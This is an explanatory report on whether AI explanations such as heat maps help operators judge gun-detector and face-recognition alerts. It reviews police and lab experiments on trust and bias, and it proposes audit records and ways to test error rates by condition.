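The developer of a gun detector has the network's parameters, the training pictures and the time that the method requires. According to Görgün and colleagues, VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate an image for a label and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network. At two and a half minutes each, 1,000 units would take about 42 hours, which is acceptable for something a developer does once for each version of the software. Looking at the images, forming a suspicion and staging scenes to test it takes longer.

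Geirhos and colleagues also recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network rather than confirming a claim about it. For example, if the image contains a hand, that is a good reason to test the detector on footage of hands. But a buyer should not accept a vendor's claim that the detector ignores hands just because the image doesn't contain one. A police force or school with a sealed product can't generate the images itself, because the search needs gradients from inside the network.

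Feature visualisation could not help an operator tell a correct alert from a false one, which is a more basic problem than speed. The image for "handgun" would be the same whether the camera had filmed a pistol, an umbrella or a bag of crisps. It might even do harm, because a generated picture of a gun beside a blurry frame could encourage the operator to see a gun in the frame as well.

Operators could still benefit from the developer's findings through training. If staged scenes confirmed that a closed hand raises the score, the training could include a warning such as "This detector often mistakes small dark objects in a closed hand for guns", with a few photographs of past false alarms. Operators could remember this without interpreting a generated image during an alert, but someone would have to measure whether it improved their decisions.

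## Whether explanations help operators judge alerts

An explanation helps operators if they pass on more of the real alerts and cancel more of the false alarms. Operators may trust the system more, like the display better or decide faster without making better decisions. The police experiments mostly measured trust, which is easier because the researchers don't need to know the right answer.

### Better judgment or readier acceptance

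Suppose a monitoring centre tests three displays on 200 recorded alerts, of which 100 are real. These results are invented:

| Display | Real alerts accepted | False alarms rejected | Correct decisions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90 | 80 | 170 | 2.12 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95 | 70 | 165 | 2.17 |
| Informative explanation | 95 | 90 | 185 | 2.93 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart:

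discrimination = probit(share of real alerts accepted) − probit(share of false alarms accepted)

The probit function converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Operators are much better at telling guns from other objects with the informative explanation, but hardly better with the persuasive one, which makes them accept more alerts whether or not the object is a gun.

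The difference matters more when guns are rare. If only 100 of 10,600 alerts show real guns, the persuasive explanation leads operators to forward five more real alerts and 1,050 more false alarms. A trial that reported only the five extra guns, or only the rise in trust, would make the explanation look like a success.

Trust can rise even when an explanation is useless or wrong. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 people in which an AI system made the same wrong decisions for two groups. People who saw a misleading explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) summarise another experiment, in which people tried to spot fake reviews with a classifier's help. Highlighted words increased their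 trust in the classifier even when the words were chosen at random.

The public reacts similarly. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that any form of explanation strengthened citizens' trust, possibly because people value the effort to explain. This finding may give a police force good reason to explain itself to the public, but it doesn't show whether the force's operators judge alerts well.

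### Escape routes and an officer's intuition

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with written cases about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places where the officer could help seal off the area.

The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would favour. For the robbery, they favoured the one near the motorway, because cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended either this place or the other one, with or without a short reason. Officers were shown a version at random. Some officers didn't finish all three cases, which left 294 answers.

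The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Against the expected police judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.38 points less when it went against the expected judgment (p = .003). Giving a reason raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .328). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. There was also no significant difference in the effect of reasons between recommendations that went against the expected judgment and those that matched it (p = .42), although in the table reasons seem to have helped when the two conflicted.

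Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds that officers followed the recommendation, although the evidence for this was weak (p = .045).

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias (accepting advice that agrees with what they already think) than to automation bias. They see this as some protection, since officers can overrule a faulty system. The experiment can't show whether officers would overrule it in the right cases, because neither place was the correct answer. Officers who trust only advice they agree with will reject the system's useful corrections along with its mistakes. However, the officers' average trust in advice they disagreed with was above the middle of the scale, so they did not dismiss it.

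The reasons given were also hard to use. For example, one was that robbery suspects often flee by the motorway. An experienced officer already knows this and can't check whether it is true of the robbery in question. A reason that pointed to something visible might have had more effect.

Which bias affects a camera operator probably depends on how often the alerts are correct. If 105 of the last 106 gun alerts were false, the operator will expect another false alarm, and confirmation bias could lead them to cancel a real alert. Automation bias is more likely when a system is almost always right. Selten and colleagues note that it occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. It therefore seems more likely with the Metropolitan Police's face matches, more than 99 per cent of which were correct, than with a school's gun detector.

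### Eight rounds of choosing a patrol area

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came closer to measuring whether people made good decisions. They tested 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants had three minutes to choose an area for police patrols. They read investigation notes, made a first choice, saw which area an AI assistant recommended, and made a final choice.

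Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw an explanation in text, in pictures or in both. The explanation included a confidence percentage, the main factors with their percentage shares, and a similar past case.

No kind of explanation improved "appropriate trust", which by the simplest of the four measures meant following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Officers who saw text and pictures averaged 61 on a trust scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But only about three of the 12 officers saw each of the four displays, and Mehrotra and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. The lay participants' trust did not differ significantly between displays (p = .479). They rated pictures, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation, but their decisions were no better.

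The study's design made it hard for any explanation to succeed. The researchers decided in advance that the AI would be right in two of the four rounds where they classed its trustworthiness as high, and in two of the four where they classed it as low. So even a perfect understanding of how trustworthy the AI was could not have helped a participant decide when to follow it.

The investigation notes were a better guide. They pointed to the right area in five of the eight rounds, so someone who ignored the AI and always followed the notes would have scored five. The officers averaged about four and the lay participants about three.

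The participants' comments suggest that both biases influenced their decisions. Half of the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. Twelve of the lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. An operator with a minute to judge an alert has an even stronger incentive to accept the answer unchecked.

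### What police staff ask for

In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use a program that classifies texts. These employees cared more about whether an explanation was useful and easy to use than about whether it made the program understandable. Beer, Mindlin and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* that the employees also preferred plain language to graphics and numbers.

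Citing the same research, Zocholl and colleagues report that people who had no prior opinion sometimes misread an explanation so badly that their decision contradicted both the system's output and the explanation. This could easily happen with a heat map that uses red for evidence in favour of "handgun" and blue for evidence against it, because an operator who didn't know the colour code might think a blue patch marked the gun.

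In early 2025, Beer and colleagues tested an explanation tool with four analysts at three German police departments. The analysts receive weekly predictions of which neighbourhoods face a higher risk of burglary, and the tool answered set questions about these predictions, such as which factors mattered most. The analysts liked the tool overall but found some of its language too scientific. One said a better explanation would be that a neighbourhood is low-risk because its residents can't afford expensive watches.

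That sentence is easy to understand, but it may have nothing to do with how the model made its prediction. The tool had a related weakness. The researchers had no access to the police's model, so the tool explained a substitute they had trained on historical data and the original model's labels. Depending on the region, this substitute found between a quarter and a half of the risk areas. Two analysts said the tool had improved their understanding of the police's model, even though it explained only the substitute.

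This trial took place in a real workplace and consisted of observation and interviews. It shows how analysts used the tool and what confused them, but it didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) draw on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory and treat an explanation as only one of several influences on a decision. Ideally, they say, an explanation gives an officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. Cross-checking suits camera alerts well because an operator who can't tell whether an object is a gun could look at another camera instead of relying on the score or a first impression.

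### Experiments with pictures

People cannot tell whether a predicted escape route or burglary forecast is right by looking at a map, so experiments with pictures are closer to the task of an operator judging a camera alert.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an older experiment in which a simulated aid indicated whether a soldier was present. Some participants also read why the aid gave false alarms, for example because the shading from a tree can look like a human figure. How much people trusted and relied on the aid depended on whether its errors could be explained well.

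A school could easily write this kind of warning about dark objects in a closed hand. But a plausible explanation for past errors can also persuade operators to keep relying on a poor detector. A trial would have to count operators' decisions to find out which effect is stronger.

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested heat maps with 64 people. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's score back through the layers and divides it among the units until it reaches the pixels. Participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each prediction, they saw 12 similar pictures as examples. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw heat maps for the examples.

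People with heat maps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them (p = .045). Over 14 pictures, that difference is less than one extra correct answer per person. The maps helped people notice some features the network was sensitive to, but people with maps were still wrong about four times in ten. People were also often wrong when they tried to predict what activates a single unit.

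An operator already knows the network's output and has to decide whether it is right. Predicting that output is a task for engineers or auditors. Someone could correctly predict that a detector will mistake crisps for a gun and still be unable to tell what a student in a blurred image is holding.

Heat maps can also lower people's trust in an AI. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) found that in a more difficult task, simply displaying heat maps had this effect, while maps that were easy to interpret raised trust. An operator is most likely to want help with a dark or blurred frame, and might react to a confusing map by ignoring a correct alert. Again, the experiment concerned trust and use of the AI, so it doesn't show how often such an operator would be wrong.

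Other results are more encouraging. In a well-known demonstration described by Alqaraawi and colleagues, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted it less after they saw explanations of its mistakes. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which visual explanations led people to use a classifier's recommendations more appropriately. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

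These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of an explanation depends on whether it reveals something a person can use. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. A strong colour on the student's hand is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the detector has found a gun or that it reacts to hands.

### An answer that is cheap to check

Computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide only if it makes the system's answer easier to check. Someone solving a maze, for example, can trace a suggested route in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors that led a program to choose the route would not help them check it, even if the list was accurate.

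The argument fits much of the evidence. The reasons in the escape-route experiment gave officers nothing to check. In the patrol experiment, some lay participants gave up checking because it took too much effort. Alqaraawi and colleagues also describe a quiz-game study in which the system highlighted matching words in the question and its proposed answer. Players decided faster whether to trust the answer, probably because the highlighting showed them where to look.

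A simple rule describes when checking is worthwhile:

check if c < p × L

Checking an alert is worthwhile when c < pL, where c is the time the check takes, p is the chance that it reveals a mistake, and L is the loss avoided by correcting the mistake, expressed in the operator's time. If p is 0.2 and L is 100 seconds, pL is 20 seconds, so a 10-second check is worth making but a 30-second check isn't. For an alert that may lead police to draw their guns, L is far larger, so even a slow check would be worthwhile. But an operator with other alerts waiting may give more weight to the time a check takes than to a loss that falls on someone else, which is a reason to make the check as short as possible.

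What would make it shorter depends on the kind of alert:

| Alert | What the operator has to find out | Display that could make this quicker |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | Whether the object is a gun | An unmarked close-up and a short clip |
| Face match | Whether two similar faces belong to one person | Both photographs at the same size, with other frames and the next best match |
| Unusual behaviour | What the system found unusual, and whether it matters | A clip with a sentence such as "Stood still for 14 minutes" |

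For the invented crisps alert, a sharp close-up could show the printing on the bag, and a clip could show the student eating from it. A heat map would at best direct the operator to the right part of the picture, which a box round the object already does.

Omnilert says its gun alerts contain a still image, an annotated close-up and a short video clip. It argues that the seconds before and after a detection provide context that one frame can't. This is marketing, and the company gives no measurements of how much the clip improves decisions, but the reasoning is sound.

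The Kenwood alert shows the limits of this approach. The principal had a video and enlarged the picture but, by her own account, missed the cancellation. The annotation in a close-up may also influence the decision, because operators may expect to see a gun in a box marked "gun". It would be worth testing whether they judge better when they see the unmarked picture first.

Even when a face match is wrong, the two people usually look similar, so a heat map of the matching regions would draw attention to similarities that an operator who expects a match could easily take as confirmation. Pointing out differences, such as the shape of an ear or a scar that appears in only one photograph, may be more useful. This is an inference from the police experiments on confirmation bias, which did not involve faces.

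Explanations in words can help most with behaviour alerts, because the footage may not show what triggered them. An explanation such as "Stood still for 14 minutes; most people here stay less than three" gives the operator a claim to check against the recording, provided it is based on what the system measured.

Fok and Weld's argument may be too strict in one respect. A warning that a detector often mistakes objects in a closed hand for guns doesn't show whether the current alert is correct, but it may prompt the operator to look at the hand more carefully. Such warnings could improve decisions by changing which alerts operators check.

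### Confidence, wording and order

Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 British criminal investigators about a planned AI tool. The interviews suggested that the tool should provide a summary report justifying its output, along with its level of confidence. One investigator wanted the tool to indicate when its output was uncertain. The confidence level could be given as a number or as a phrase from the "probability yardstick" that intelligence analysts use, which runs from "Remote chance" to "Almost certain".

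Describing an alert's probability in words avoids the false precision of "87%". But if one gun alert in 106 is real, "Remote chance" is a fair description, and an operator who reads it might cancel the alert without looking. A count of how many past alerts were real would carry the same risk. The display could show an instruction first, such as "Check the object in the right hand", and give the count after the operator has looked.

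The patrol experiment can't show whether a confidence figure works better than an explanation, because its explanations included both a percentage and reasons. A trial would need four displays to separate their effects: the figure alone, the reasons alone, both, and neither. Alqaraawi and colleagues used this design to vary heat maps and classification scores independently.

The order of information may also matter. Mehrotra and colleagues discuss "cognitive forcing", a family of techniques that make people think before they accept a system's answer, and cite evidence that it can help people trust a system the right amount. One technique is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. For example, an operator could label the object in an unmarked picture before seeing the detector's label. But the participants in the patrol experiment also chose first, and many officers then used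 the AI to confirm their choice. Asking for an early decision may therefore reduce automation bias but strengthen confirmation bias. It would also take several seconds of the operator's minute.

Zocholl and colleagues recommend plain language and a single number. They also recommend case-specific studies of whether people interpret an explanation correctly, and staff training in both AI and the explanations. For a gun alert, such a study could start by asking operators what a score of 0.87 means. If many answered "an 87 per cent chance of a gun", the force should remove the figure before trying a better heat map.

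### Europol's case for explaining anyway

Zocholl and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage both biases and don't guarantee better decisions, but they argue that it is riskier for police to do without them. They say AI systems inform more and more decisions while explanation methods lag behind, so a growing number of decisions rest on unexplained outputs. They also warn that police who fail to meet their legal duties to explain could lose public trust.

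The argument for explanations is strongest for the people who build and buy these systems. One illustration shows heat maps for two versions of a pistol classifier. The older version had learned something meaningless, and the maps show how it differs from the newer one. Finding such a fault before a police force uses the classifier could prevent many false alarms without requiring operators to read heat maps.

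The case for showing explanations on the operator's screen is weaker than the case for using them during development. Zocholl and colleagues offer no measurement showing that officers make worse decisions without explanations, and the police experiments found no clear benefit from adding them. An operator without a heat map can still use the picture, the clip, the record of past alerts and a warning about known mistakes, all of which are easier to understand. A force could follow Europol's researchers by requiring explanations during development and still leave heat maps off the alert.

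### A trial with serving operators

None of these police studies tested explanations of camera alerts with on-duty officers. The officers in the escape-route experiment answered an online survey, those in the patrol experiment had retired, and the German analysts worked with burglary forecasts. The results are a reason to doubt that heat maps will help operators, but they aren't conclusive.

A monitoring centre could test whether explanations help operators judge alerts by showing them the same recorded alerts with different displays, chosen at random, and counting correct decisions separately for real alerts and false alarms. Suppose operators now reject 80 per cent of false alarms and the centre hopes a close-up and clip will raise this to 85 per cent. It would need about 900 judgments of false alarms for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual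 significance level. It would need more if the same operators made many of the judgments, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

A centre may have only a handful of recordings of real guns, so it would have to stage others for the test with actors and replica weapons. If half the test alerts showed guns, operators would learn to expect them and might accept more alerts than they do at work. Mixing a few staged alerts into ordinary shifts would be more realistic, but the centre would need a safeguard to stop any of them from reaching the police.

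## Auditing alerts afterwards

An operator has about a minute to judge an alert, but an auditor can spend a day on it. Explanations that are too slow or too technical for the operator's screen may therefore still be useful in an audit. Three people might look again at the invented crisps alert:

| Who | What they ask | What they need | Explanation most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, rechecking one alert | Was there a gun? | The original frames, a clip and other cameras | A close-up, and a list of the detector's known mistakes |
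| A supervisor, reviewing the decision | Was it reasonable to cancel the alert or pass it on? | The screen as the operator saw it, the times, and the operator's reason | The one the operator saw, unchanged |
| An outside examiner, testing the system | How often does it go wrong, and when? | Many alerts with known outcomes, staged footage, and a way to run the detector | Heat maps from many alerts, and tests on altered pictures |

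Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, draw a similar distinction from their work on more than a hundred projects. Developers need to find out what patterns a model has learned, while people who act on a prediction need to know whether that prediction is reliable. In one example, a system predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. If an explanation ranks the outcome of an old investigation among the most important inputs, the developer knows that the model trained on information it won't have in real use.

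A supervisor who already knows that the object was a bag of crisps may think it was careless to judge it to be anything else. It would be fairer to judge the decision first, using what the operator saw on screen, and look up the outcome afterwards.

### Heat maps in groups

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) make the best case for explanations in system audits in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

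Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can study thousands of heat maps one by one, so they also developed a way to group them, called SpRAy:

1. Make a heat map for every picture with the chosen label.
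2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link maps that resemble each other and let software look for separate groups.
4. Estimate the number of groups and show them to a person.

The last step uses numbers called eigenvalues, which the software calculates from the links. The number of eigenvalues close to zero is roughly the number of separate groups. If the first five for a set of gun alerts were 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.35 and 0.38, the jump after 0.02 would suggest three groups. A person might find that one group marks barrels, another closed hands and another the date the camera prints in the corner.

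SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this blue padding as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heat maps for all 20 labels by eye and missed this. They found it only when software compared many maps. In other cases, a single explanation can be enough to make a bias in the training pictures obvious, as Zocholl and colleagues, the Europol researchers, write.

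Europol's maps of the pistol classifier, made with a method called gScoreCAM, show that the marked area changed after developers improved the training pictures and retrained the network. But Zocholl and colleagues give no error rates for either version. To find out whether the newer version makes fewer mistakes, an examiner would have to run both on the same pictures and count false alarms and missed pistols.

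Grouping gun alerts would take some adjustment because the shrunken maps keep their layout. That suits a tag that is always in the same corner, but a student's hand can be anywhere in the frame. The examiner could crop each frame to the detector's box and group the crops, then group the full frames separately to catch things like a printed date. At the 70 to 170 seconds per picture reported for D-RISE, 1,000 alerts would take 19 to 47 hours, which is manageable for an audit.

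### A shortcut nobody suspected

These successes don't show how often an examiner would miss a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by building shortcuts into networks. The networks judged bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and dog breed from photographs. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures for one label.

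They then added the same cue to new pictures with other labels. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the chosen label, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. They therefore knew in advance what a correct explanation should show.

They compared heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated pictures score close to 0. These are the results for bone age and the hospital tag:

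| Comparison | Gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network, picture with a tag: match with a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, picture with a tag: match with the same map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Picture without a tag: match between the two networks' maps | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

As the first row shows, the maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the network didn't use it. An examiner could therefore order a developer to fix a fault that didn't exist.

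The last row represents an examiner who doesn't suspect the tag and sees only pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut to this examiner. Their figures support this less clearly than their text suggests. The researchers treat anything from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the four methods did produce noticeably different maps for the two networks. However, an examiner usually has no normal version of the network to compare with. A blurred background was harder still to detect, and the heat maps didn't reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

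TCAV, which tests a network for a named concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and was less prone to false positives. It also detected the blur less reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median answers were:

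| Help | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty network, although heat maps and TCAV made people more hesitant about it than about the normal one. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it.

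*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation method do this.

The results from Lapuschkin and Adebayo are compatible. Lapuschkin's horse photographs contained the source tag, so the maps could mark it, whereas Adebayo's examiner, who didn't suspect a cue, saw no pictures containing it. An examiner of gun alerts should therefore start with the false alarms, because whatever misled the detector is probably somewhere in those frames. Someone still needs to test any suspected cue by removing it. This approach won't find a shortcut that only causes missed guns, since a missed gun leaves no alert to examine.

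### Counting errors by condition

An examiner can also test the detector without using explanations of its alerts, by running it on footage with known contents and counting errors separately for each kind of light, camera, object and group of people. Separate counts matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of phones by day and 8 per cent at dusk, and a fifth of the phones were filmed at dusk, the average is only 2 per cent.

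The number of clips needed for such tests grows quickly. Three levels of light, four cameras, ten objects and four groups of people make 480 combinations, or 24,000 clips at 50 clips each. The tests also cover only the conditions on the examiner's list. Heat maps can help the examiner find conditions to add, such as a closed hand.

According to the UK government's *Summary* (2025), British police run a face search on the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, comparing images from sources such as CCTV and doorbells with about 19 million custody photographs. The search doesn't send live alerts, but an operator must judge the proposed matches, much as with a face alert. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the search and found that at the police's setting, it returned the right person more than 99 per cent of the time if their photograph was in the database. In some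 circumstances, however, it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain groups in its results.

Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. A false match was about 100 times as likely for an Asian person as for a white person. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* adds that this gap appeared at a lower accuracy setting, so the rates would differ at a stricter one. Testers found the gap by running many searches for people whose identity they knew. A heat map of one false match would not have revealed it, because it would show only which features of the two faces looked alike.

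The response to the finding shows why an audit record should include the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, police leaders raised the threshold after the laboratory found the problem in 2024, reducing both false and correct matches. They lowered it again in November 2024, the same month they told chief constables about the change. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects.

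The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out in December 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. UNICRI's *Transparency in action* recommends giving expert audiences a system's performance figures, details of its test data and the results of audits.

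### Two tests of the same software

Good tests of the same system can still produce different results. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) evaluated Essex Police's live face recognition, and the University of Cambridge ran a field trial of it. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that at a threshold of 55, NPL found that the system recognised 89 per cent of people on the watchlist, while Cambridge found only 50.7 per cent. NPL also found that the false match rate depended heavily on the size of the watchlist. The rate mentioned earlier, one in 5,700, was for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, and it fell to one in 57,000 with 1,800.

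The tests also differed on bias. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that in the Cambridge trial, the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than other participants. The laboratory found a difference in the same direction between Black and white men, but it was not statistically significant. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 and found no significant differences between groups at 55 or 63, but the paper gives no result for 50.

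The Cambridge trial produced too few false matches to show much about racial bias. ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단* reports six among 188 participants, four of them involving Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of observations. If false matches occurred at random, four or more of the six would involve Black people about 3 per cent of the time. This imbalance is a reason to test further, though one participant who resembled somebody on the watchlist could account for several of the six.

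Auditors should also work from the original test report. The vendor, Corsight AI (2026), gives a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent in its press release. This is ten times the figure in Biometric Update, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. Corsight AI also says that the test footage covered different camera angles, lighting and times of day. A buyer should ask for the error rate in each of these conditions, because a test on varied footage can still yield only a single average.

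### What the police inspectors could not find out

An error rate doesn't show whether an error harmed a particular person. When the police inspectorate reviewed use of the national face search, it couldn't establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, Biometric Update reports. It also found that forces kept inconsistent records and often lacked the information to judge how well they used the technology.

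Forces must audit 1 per cent of their face searches, but these audits were often missing too. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two auditors had no access to the database, and 22 forces sent in an incomplete return or none.

### An explanation made after an update

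Suppose the vendor updates the gun detector in March, and in May a lawyer asks why the bag of crisps set off an alert before the update. A heat map from the new version explains only the 0.62 that this version gives the frame, not the original 0.87. In the earlier example, even retraining on the same pictures produced weights for the object ranging from 0.35 to 0.66, and an update may change the pictures as well.

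To explain the original score, the vendor has to keep the old version working. The examiner can check that version by running it on the stored frame. If the score isn't 0.87, the picture, the settings or the software has changed. Even if the score matches, a method that uses random masks may produce a slightly different map, so the record should include the map the operator saw.

Changing only the threshold can also make an explanation out of date. With the grey cover, the object and the posture together scored 0.85, which passed the threshold of 0.80. At a threshold of 0.86, they would not pass without the background, even though every weight would stay the same.

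Auditors may be unable to reconstruct a face match. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, police destroy the watchlist after each live operation, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match. This protects innocent people, but auditors can't later find the next best match or look for wanted people the system missed. The system therefore has to record the next best score when it sends the alert.

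The new version's explanation is still useful for checking whether the update fixed a known fault. The record should keep it separate from the original explanation.

### A record for the crisps alert

An audit record for the invented alert might look like this. The last column shows how good the grounds are for including each field:

| Field | Entry | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Frames kept | The frame as the detector received it, and a 20-second clip | Strong |
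| Model version | Detector 3.2, with its settings | Strong |
| Score and threshold | 0.87 and 0.80 | Strong |
| Key inputs, with ranges | Object 0.59 (0.35 to 0.66), posture 0.20 (0.15 to 0.44); grey cover, ranges from five retrained versions | Weak |
| Past share of true alerts | 3 of the last 318 similar alerts | Mixed |
| Operator's reason, written before seeing the explanation | "Flat packet with printing on it. He eats from it." | Weak |
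| Action | Cancelled after 35 seconds; everyone who received the alert was told | Strong |
| Outcome | Bag of crisps, according to the clip; nobody checked on site | Strong, if the source is given |

All three audits need the original picture, and nobody can rerun the detector without it. But the clip shows a student who did nothing wrong, so the school should set a deletion date that leaves time for a complaint. Someone also has to check that the school deletes the clip, because the inspectors found custody photographs still searchable after police should have deleted them.

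The model version, score and threshold show which system raised the alert and by how much its score exceeded the threshold. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official UK log, lists the threshold, watchlist size, number of cameras, faces seen, and correct and incorrect alerts for each deployment. It has no column for the software version, so a reader can't tell whether an update caused a change in the results.

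The weights and ranges given for the key inputs can help an examiner choose what to test, but they are weak evidence of what caused the alert, because another method or cover could rank the inputs differently. A supervisor should not use them to decide whether the operator was careless.

The share of past alerts that were true shows what the operator could reasonably have expected. This figure can be accurate, but its effect on decisions is untested.

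If the operator writes the reason for a decision after seeing a heat map, the supervisor can't tell whether it is an independent judgment or a description of the map. Writing the reason first may not remove bias, as the patrol experiment suggested, and people can also give a sensible reason that isn't what persuaded them. To save time, the operator could act on the alert first, then write one line before opening the explanation.

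**Action.** The entry should give the time and list who received each message, because a cancellation can go unnoticed, as at Kenwood.

The outcome entry has to record how the object was identified. If the only evidence is the operator's decision to cancel, counting the alert as a confirmed false alarm would make every cancellation look correct. A second person could check a random sample of cancelled alerts without seeing the operator's decision. The examiner would still need staged footage to count missed guns.
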